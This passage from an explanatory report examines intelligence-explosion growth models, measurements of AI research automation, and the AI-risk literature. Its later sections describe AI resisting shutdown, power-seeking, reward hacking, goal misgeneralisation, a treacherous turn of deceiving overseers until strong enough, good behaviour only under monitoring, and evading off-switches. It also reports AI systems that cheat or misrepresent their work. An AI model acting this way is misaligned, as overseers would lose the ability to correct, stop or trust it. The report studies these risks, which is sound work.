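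Finally, economists tested the Jones equation on economies that grow by a few per cent a year, but an intelligence explosion would increase research labour by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress immediately. In practice, they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish, however talented they were.

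### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

If the worked example continues past nine doublings, A becomes infinite after about 19 months. Each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into that time. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will happen, but its cause is useful to know because it also affects how the explosion would unfold before then.

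Ord writes the fully automated model as

dA/dt = k · A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β.

Ord calls this exponent r, but it is not the ratio λ/β. Both are about 1.39 in the worked example because β is so close to 1. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is greater than 1, the curve becomes vertical at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In this model, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity.

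That result depends on the choice of a power of A. Ord also considers

dA/dt = A log A,

whose solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), where A₀ is the starting value. This eventually overtakes every exponential, and the number of digits in A itself grows exponentially. Yet A stays finite at every date. Such growth could arise if A counts artificial researchers and each one gets slightly more productive as their number rises, because they learn from one another. It is a narrow case, though, and small diminishing returns would be enough to prevent it.

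A more important assumption is that AI improves continuously. In reality it improves in rounds, and each round takes time. Ord calls this the generation time: how long it takes to get from one AI system to the improved successor it helped build. If A_n is the quality after n rounds, then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

where f(A_n) is the gain from the next round. After any finite number of rounds, A is still finite, however large the gains. If every round takes at least a day, or even a second, there can be no singularity.

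Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to infinity. In a simple example the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985, AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. After four years there have been infinitely many doublings. Enormous gains cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. If the time for generation n shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, the total time is infinite, and A never reaches a singularity even if every generation multiplies it by 2^A.

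Generation times are unlikely to approach zero. AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but the gains are limited if the model stays the same. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the most advanced method of printing chips could take decades. Ord therefore thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Progress would start at its present exponential rate, then grow faster than exponentially as AI took over the work of improving AI and generations got shorter. Once generations could get no shorter, growth would become exponential again, at a much faster rate, and eventually level off.

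The process could still be dangerous without a singularity. If AI made progress ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of advances, leaving much less time to solve safety problems. People also could not easily tell whether a singularity was coming, even if they saw faster-than-exponential growth, such as rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

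### Would computing power run out?

If the stock of chips stays fixed, a shortage of computing power for experiments could stop an explosion even with millions of artificial researchers. Whether it does depends on how easily more thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for fixed computing power, but if it is below 1, research output has a ceiling however many researchers there are.

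*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If the companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are probably good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, well above 1.

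Whitfill and Wu then assumed that a realistic experiment needs more computing power as the largest models grow, so they replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages, and they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all. An explosion would then be possible only if ideas got easier to find over time, and if they did, human researchers could start one without AI.

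More efficient algorithms alone would not solve this problem, since they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion. Researchers would have to learn more from small experiments. They already use small models to predict how large ones will perform, and better methods might let them learn more this way.

The data are not enough to show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that spending on research computing was always a third of spending on training. The exact ratio would not matter if it stayed constant, but they did not know whether it had.

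A middle case also counts against an explosion. Ho and Whitfill considered a σ of exactly 1, with computing power accounting for about two thirds of research spending. Labour then contributes only a third of the effect, so they divided r by three. Their highest central estimate falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the others are lower. Chan and colleagues did not apply this correction in their worked example. If they had, the same data would have pointed to a slowdown.

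But a ceiling on the speed of progress can still be high. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) considers a σ of about 0.83, which is low enough to prevent endless acceleration. Under the formula he discusses, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would still make software progress about 30 times faster. Some economic models that rule out an intelligence explosion in the mathematical sense therefore still allow one in the everyday sense, at least for a while.

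The stock of chips would not stay fixed for long either, because AI revenue would pay for more. Cunningham and colleagues find that this economic loop could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not, though the loop would be slower because the chips and data centres have to be built.

### What if AI cannot do all of the research?

The calculations so far assume full automation. Suppose instead that training an AI system involves two necessary processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power for that process to zero, the total falls only by half. Some improvements also have a limit. Code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time and then slows until AI can help with whatever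 is holding it back.

Tadepalli modelled this problem without assuming that AI ever automates everything. He separates the share of research tasks that AI can do, which he calls capability, from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power, which he calls efficiency. In his model, an explosion happens only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people become a bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks and the artificial workforce does not grow.

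Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimated capability from time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He combined METR's measurements of time horizons with data on how long research tasks take people. He estimated that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to humans.

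Tadepalli then calculated a separate r for each kind of progress. The central estimate was 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, whose 95% interval ran from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew random values for all the uncertain inputs 200,000 times, both r values exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor and come from a period before extensive automation. His model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training.

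Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. None of the cases in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Forecasters would therefore learn more from better measurements of the rate of efficiency progress than from better measurements of everything else in the model combined.

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On their rough estimates, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, while its engineers came to report that AI made them four times as productive. Even if that is true, it works out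 at

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% a point. The engineers very likely overestimated the gain, so the real figure is probably lower. But it is an average over the whole period, and the gain per point seems to be rising.

An acceleration might also stay narrow. AI can quickly check whether a new algorithm trains a model faster, so the abilities that help it improve algorithms could advance much faster than those whose results are harder to check. But a narrow system might discover a much more efficient way of learning, and the acceleration would then spread to other fields.

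### Long training runs

The largest training runs can take three months or more, but in the worked example, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks. To keep up that pace, developers would need either much larger gains from each run or ways to improve a model without retraining it from scratch.

Developers already improve finished models with further training and better tools, and more efficient algorithms could shorten the main training run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* argues that training runs and experiments could get progressively faster, so that progress keeps accelerating. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far this could go. Ord expects the time needed to produce each new generation of AI to reach a minimum eventually, which would limit the acceleration but not undo earlier gains.

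### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and that its leading philosophical defenders, Bostrom and David Chalmers, did not provide enough. Genewein and colleagues cite his paper when they call sustained hyperbolic growth, the kind that leads to a singularity, a strong assumption.

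One of Thorstad's reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion is that good ideas get harder to find. The standard model already includes this in β, and an explosion can still happen if the artificial workforce grows fast enough to compensate. His argument therefore does not rule out an explosion, but the estimates of r are too uncertain to refute it.

He also argues that a single component that resists improvement can hold back the rest. This objection remains strong because testing new ideas still requires experiments and there are still tasks that AI cannot do. Nobody has good data on how much these constraints would slow progress.

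Physical limits are another of Ord's reasons for doubt. They guarantee that growth will end, but not that it will end soon. Even if a model of explosive growth is accurate for only a year or two, ability might increase enormously in that time. Ord adds that progress could stop well short of these limits, for example because neural networks are not the best possible design.

Thorstad's last argument is that exponential increases in computing power have produced only steady, roughly linear gains in performance at tasks such as chess. But whether the gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about ten to one, and a player rated 800 points above has odds of about a hundred to one, so a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Ord sees no agreement on which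 scale is the natural one for intelligence. Without an agreed scale, the chess record cannot show whether returns are high enough for an explosion.

Thorstad and the economists are also partly discussing different things. In the worked example, software becomes 512 times as efficient, so a company can run 512 times as many artificial researchers on the same chips. Thorstad could accept this and still deny that any of them would be much more intelligent than a person. Ord calls the process in such models a "labour explosion" and says we still lack a model of an actual intelligence explosion.

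## How much AI research do machines already do, and when do experts expect superintelligence?

The growth models need figures that only AI companies have, because these companies usually use their new systems internally first. Anthropic and OpenAI published some of these figures in 2026. Most show how much work AI does, which is easier to measure than whether that work makes AI improve faster.

### Code

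AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues report. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers also produce eight times as much code as in 2021–2025.

Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, supposed that Anthropic's staff used to spend half their time coding, and that AI has not sped up the other half at all. A standard economic model then gives a gain per researcher of

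8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

The gain for the company as a whole is smaller, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. Kwa uses an estimate from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55. With that weight, research goes 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast.

Even 2.8 may be too high, because AI tends to write longer code for the same result. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten open-source developers wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI (95% interval). Correcting for this brings Kwa's estimate down to about 2. People also ask AI for code they would not have bothered to write themselves. Kwa settles on about 2.5 per researcher, though some of his colleagues disagree.

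People's estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable. Developers in the same trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who remained probably gained less from AI than average, so the new results are weak evidence. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times.

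### Whole research tasks

Anthropic also estimated the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. It is a better measure than lines of code, but the work left to people still limits how fast research goes overall. If AI did 26% of the old workload instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI also helps with much of the remaining work, so the real gain could be larger.

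OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000.

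An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company measured its agents' success up to July. OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a person, and an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded sessions with unclear outcomes. Researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, so the results do not describe AI research as a whole. If they hand over harder tasks as agents improve, the success rate will understate progress.

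People still steered the agents a lot. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. By mid-August agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation, but very little of their output was high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, though they also had much more computing power.

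Reliability is one remaining weakness. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Judgement is harder to assess. AI did badly at designing tests for METR, but in some situations it predicts better than experts which research ideas will work. An automated system has also written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference.

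### Time horizons

METR tests public models itself, so its time horizons do not depend on companies' claims about their own products. It pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve to the results to find the system's time horizon.

Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours by November 2026. If the trend continued, it would reach about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, by mid-2028. Based on tentative extrapolations, Chan and colleagues estimate that months-long AI research projects will also be automated by then.

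A 27-hour horizon does not mean AI can replace an employee for three days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people it times are new to each task, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project. The tasks are also self-contained, and a program can score them. AI does substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole.

METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for errors in such estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than the figure of 27 hours, though it could also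 be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possibility that has not been tested.

Even people who follow these measurements closely find them hard to forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March one model had reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66, and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. November's figure was close to her original forecast, but METR had added harder tasks by then, so the two are not strictly comparable.

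### Has AI progress sped up?

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks.

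Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from other developers lowers the result to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

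METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. A change of method can also speed up progress, and for a while this can look like a feedback loop. In an earlier case, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because developers had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

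Outsiders cannot check METR's explanation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic said was to avoid helping competitors. METR's conclusion still deserves more weight than a company's own claim, since METR saw the data and took no payment.

Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document described a speedup above 2 as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The estimate is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the difference matters only because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold.

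If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have more than doubled the speed at which researchers work. On Kwa's assumptions, a doubling requires them to work about 3.5 times as fast, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrives at about 10 times. She reasons that models improve through larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for models to improve twice as fast. If labour and computing power contribute equally to finding better algorithms, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure further. Much of the disagreement arises because Kwa calculates what it takes to double the speed of research, while Cotra calculates what it takes to double the speed at which models improve.

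### What would show that the loop sustains itself?

A company could double its speed once and then stay at the new pace. Software efficiency that doubled at ever shorter intervals while computing power and staff stayed the same would be clear evidence of a self-sustaining loop. No company keeps these constant, so researchers have to estimate the effect of AI separately.

The fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported fell short of the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' rough test, which requires a gain of 15% per point on the Epoch index. Theirs was about 9%. Cotra reports that Anthropic staff now informally estimate a gain of about twelvefold from internal models. At 15% per point, going from fourfold to twelvefold would take about eight points (1.15^8 ≈ 3.1), so the recent gains are above the threshold if the internal models are less than eight points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8.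 But this calculation relies on people's impressions of their own productivity, which the 2025 trial showed can be wrong even about the direction of the effect.

Chan and colleagues would replace such impressions with regular reports on the share of research contributions that AI produces and on how fast algorithms become more efficient. They also want to know how companies divide research spending among human researchers, experiments and running AI researchers, because estimates of the returns to research effort depend on that split. They think the gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but that newer systems are probably approaching it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

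### What AI researchers expect

In August and September 2025, before most of these measurements existed, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about where automation would lead for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They had invited 182 people, found through publications, conference workshops and personal recommendations. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics and five came from elsewhere. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Field identified the themes alone, and Claude sorted some answers into categories, so the counts are approximate. People who agree to an interview on this subject may take it more seriously than most.

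Twenty of the 25 researchers considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea of recursive self-improvement. Most described a similar path from coding assistants to autonomous AI researchers. Company researchers mostly expected incremental improvements to be enough, while academics more often expected obstacles that would need a conceptual breakthrough.

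Much of this disagreement is about research judgement. Fifteen participants distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that even experts struggle to recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance, and that models tend to learn what is typical rather than exceptional. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible constraint, and five mentioned data.

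The split between companies and universities has several possible causes. Company staff have seen earlier objections fail, but they also work for businesses that gain from optimistic claims, and believers in fast progress are more likely to join them. Academics told Field and colleagues that academic culture rewards scepticism. Events since then have favoured the company researchers' view of AI's ability to carry out research. One of these researchers gave a 40-hour time horizon, then about five doublings away, as a milestone, and public models have since covered more than three of those doublings. METR's results on judgement are more favourable to the sceptics.

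Future measurements may have to rely even more on company cooperation. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models in-house if they can do AI research, and only a fifth expected a public release.

### When might superintelligence arrive?

Most prominent forecasts are about AGI or automated research, not superintelligence. The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026) that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%, provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May poll of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent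 records in forecasting contests.

| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 (65% chance) |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher working under human supervision | By March 2028 (a company target) |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | About 2028–2029 |
| Superforecasters | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median) |
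| Experts | The same | 2050 (median) |

The forecasts differ partly because they define their milestones differently. Minimal AGI is the least demanding version of general intelligence. OpenAI's target covers a single occupation, which has unusually good data and many results that a program can check. The institute's milestone requires AI to beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the occupation where AI improves most slowly.

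But Hassabis also sets a high bar, since he has suggested testing whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which few 90th-percentile professionals could do. His date is still about two decades earlier than the panel's, and the panel's might have been later if the institute had not asked people to assume that the milestone would be reached this century. Much of the gap must therefore come from different beliefs about the speed of progress. Hassabis knows about unreleased systems and leads a company that benefits from high expectations, while the panel answered before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had doubled.

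None of these milestones is superintelligence in the stricter sense of outperforming large groups of experts. How soon that would follow AGI depends on whether progress keeps accelerating. Cotra calculates that naively extrapolating the acceleration at Anthropic, with each speedup leading to the next, implies superintelligence within a year. This assumes that neither a shortage of computing power nor weak research judgement slows progress.

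## What could go wrong, according to the literature?

Whenever superintelligence arrives, its effects will depend on what it aims at and who controls it. Researchers have described many possible failures, which can occur in the goal that developers specify, the goal that the system learns, people's oversight of the system, or the institutions that use it. Explanations of why AI itself would act against people's interests usually rely on two theses about goals, orthogonality and instrumental convergence.

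### Orthogonality

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, which can serve any end. A very intelligent machine could therefore devote itself to making paperclips, even though people expect very intelligent beings to have sensible goals. He allowed a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

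Bostrom left open the possibility that there are objective moral facts and that anyone who fully understood them would act on them. Even if so, a system might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to understand those facts.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, objected that the usual argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two different senses. The claim that people would lose control of a superintelligence is about general intelligence, like a human's but much greater. The orthogonality thesis is only about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, and sometimes they change them. They argue that a general superintelligence should be able to do this too, so it would have no obvious reason to stick to a goal like making paperclips. A purely instrumental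 system such as AlphaZero cannot question its goal, but it poses no threat because it has no information about anything beyond the board.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that an agent needs some standard for comparing goals, and that a paperclip maximiser has only one. It would switch to another goal, say protecting ecosystems, only if that led to more paperclips, which it almost never would. The machine could follow a moral argument and still have no reason to act on it. Häggström accepted that the reply is less secure if objective moral facts exist.

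He also described an exception in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser would then rewrite its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes two versions of the thesis using cases that depend on the environment. These cases refute the strong version, that intelligence and goals can combine freely in any environment, but not the weak version, which requires only that some suitable environment exists.

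Häggström's reply works best for an agent with a single, clear final goal. People don't have one, and AI trained on human writing may not either. The orthogonality thesis also shows only what is possible, so it removes a reason for confidence that a superintelligence would be good without showing how likely a bad one is. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers for sliding from this modest claim to the much bolder one that hostile AI is likely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic, because intelligence evolved to help organisms survive and is therefore never free of values. But that argument is about how organisms became intelligent. Training will presumably give AI values of some kind as well, and they could still be the wrong ones.

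### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems would share certain tendencies, whatever their goals, "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates this with a chess-playing robot. The robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it would then play no more chess. It also has reasons to copy itself onto other machines and to take resources from their owners. Omohundro compared the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

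Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many different final goals give an agent reasons to seek the same intermediate ones. He listed five that help an agent achieve its final goal: surviving, keeping that final goal, thinking better, improving its technology and acquiring resources. He qualified most of these. Software that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive, and an agent with good advisers may gain little from getting smarter. An agent among equally powerful rivals may lose more than it gains by expanding.

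*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group session, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker dismissing fears of AI takeover as a projection of "alpha-male psychology" onto machines. Pinker wrote that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Bostrom would agree, since this is close to the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom's argument requires only that power be useful to a machine, even if the machine doesn't enjoy having it.

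In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) also argues that agents don't necessarily pursue something by every available means just because it is useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that AI systems will seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, not just that power is useful or that many systems will seek some of it. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a wide class of environments, the best strategies for randomly chosen rewards tend to keep options open. Thorstad argues that this theorem and its successors do not establish that AI systems will seek power to that extent.

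*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the thesis that they will. It defines power, roughly, as the ability to bring about a wider range of results, and proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals will tend to prefer more of it. But often nobody can say which of two options gives more power. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might have two options. Option A lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

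An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes and dreads the fourth should choose A, which guarantees a good result, because B has a 1/6 chance of the bad one. An agent that wants only one of the four outcomes should choose B, which raises its chance of getting that outcome from 1/3 to 1/2. No measure of power can predict the choice without some information about the agent's goals.

The uncertainty mostly disappears when an agent can get nearly absolute power, because it could then bring about almost any outcome it wanted. Most goals would favour seeking such power unless the attempt had serious drawbacks or the agent already expected to do very well without it. In a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for such power and seeking it is risky, the thesis predicts much less. Tarsney's result also assumes that we know nothing about the agent's goals, but developers do influence them,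 though perhaps not reliably enough.

### When the specification is wrong

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes several "malignant" failures, which would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's potential) and leave no chance to try again. A project could fail this way only after it had succeeded in building an extraordinarily competent agent, since an AI with badly broken code would usually just not work.

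The simplest failure is perverse instantiation, in which an AI achieves its goal in a way its designers would hate. If the goal is to make people smile, the AI might paralyse their facial muscles into a smile or alter their brain chemistry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagined a superintelligence that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it gives tumours to every living person so that it can run as many medical trials as possible.

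In machine learning, a system can go wrong because its reward, the score it learns to maximise during training, was badly chosen. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for leaving as few visibly unwatered tomatoes as possible. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the red brick's height, so it learned to stand that brick on end. In the extreme case, known as wireheading, a system takes control of the score itself. If the goal of Omohundro's chess robot were to increase an internal count of its wins, it could do so without playing.

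*Superintelligence 12* gives the standard argument that a superintelligence would understand what its designers meant, but would still pursue the goal it has, not the one they meant to give it. Thorstad thinks this argument dates from a time when people expected to write goals as simple formulas, whereas language models understand instructions in context. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would give everyone tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that modern AI can interpret a crude instruction humanely, but weaker evidence about how such a system would act, because what a model writes about an imaginary case may not match what it does when a shortcut is available.

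Choosing a modest goal may not prevent infrastructure profusion. Suppose an AI only has to make 32 paperclips, which would take up almost no space. Once it has made them, it can still reduce the tiny chance that it miscounted, and then check those checks. If it values nothing else more and using resources carries no penalty, it could keep building computers and sensors forever, to humanity's detriment.

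This depends on the agent always taking the option with the highest expected value, however small the gain. An agent that stops when a result is good enough would behave differently, and so might one with a short time horizon or an aversion to risk. One participant in the *Superintelligence 12* discussion proposed telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then stop, without harming anybody or disrupting the world, and argued that if it can understand the first half of that instruction, it can understand the second. This is a strong argument that today's language models can understand both halves, but it doesn't establish whether training will make them follow both.

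The victims of mind crime are minds that the AI itself creates. To learn about human psychology, an AI might simulate people in such detail that the simulations have moral status, and then delete them. It might also create such minds to threaten someone with their suffering. Whether a simulation can suffer is an open question. A participant in the same discussion doubted that mind crime belongs on a list of malignant failures, since it would not stop living people from going about their lives and could happen more than once. It meets Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe only if the mistreatment continues on an enormous scale.

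### When the system learns the wrong goal

A system can learn the wrong goal even when developers reward exactly the right behaviour, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralisation. During training, several goals may lead to the same actions, so the reward does not show which one the system has learned. The difference appears only in new conditions.

One of Thorstad's examples is an agent that learned to open chests with keys. Collecting keys was always useful in training, so the agent came to treat it as a goal too. When it was later put in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, which learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, learned to cut them down as fast as possible and then deforested places where they were scarce.

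Thorstad points out that these were very simple agents. A model that has read about almost every area of human life has seen far more situations and can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake, so it should make crude errors less often. But a superintelligence would also meet situations that no training could include, such as being able to overpower its developers, and its earlier record cannot show how it would behave in them.

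### When oversight fails

Wrong goals would matter less if people could notice and correct them. Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is one way they might fail to notice. A weak AI with bad goals has a reason to cooperate, because people would otherwise retrain it or shut it down. As it gets smarter, it gets better at behaving well, and its developers trust it more. Once it is strong enough to resist them, it stops cooperating and pursues its real goals. While it is still weak, it might even accept being shut down if it expected its replacement to have the same goals.

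An AI could turn against humans without having deceived them from the start. Bostrom's agent that calculates pi might cooperate sincerely for years because cooperating lets it calculate more digits. If it later found that it could calculate even more by destroying humanity, it would change its behaviour at once.

If a safe and an unsafe system would both behave well, no amount of good behaviour can prove that a system is safe. It would also be unreasonable to conclude from good behaviour alone that today's AI is already hiding its intentions. To deceive anyone this way, a system has to be able to plan over long periods, understand its own situation and hide its reasoning, and researchers can test for those abilities.

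Training could produce a milder form by accident. A system that can tell when people are evaluating it may learn to behave well only then. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains how this might happen with power-seeking. Developers will penalise a system they see gaining power inappropriately, but power often helps it get results that earn rewards. Because the rewards depend on what developers can see, the penalties may teach the system to seek power discreetly, or only where monitoring is weak, even if it had no plan to betray anyone at the start.

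People might also notice a problem and be unable to stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an off switch works only if somebody recognises the danger in time, finds the machines responsible, and stops them without causing something worse. This is easy with one model on known hardware, but much harder if copies are running in several countries, other systems have already acted on their output, or hospitals and power grids depend on them.

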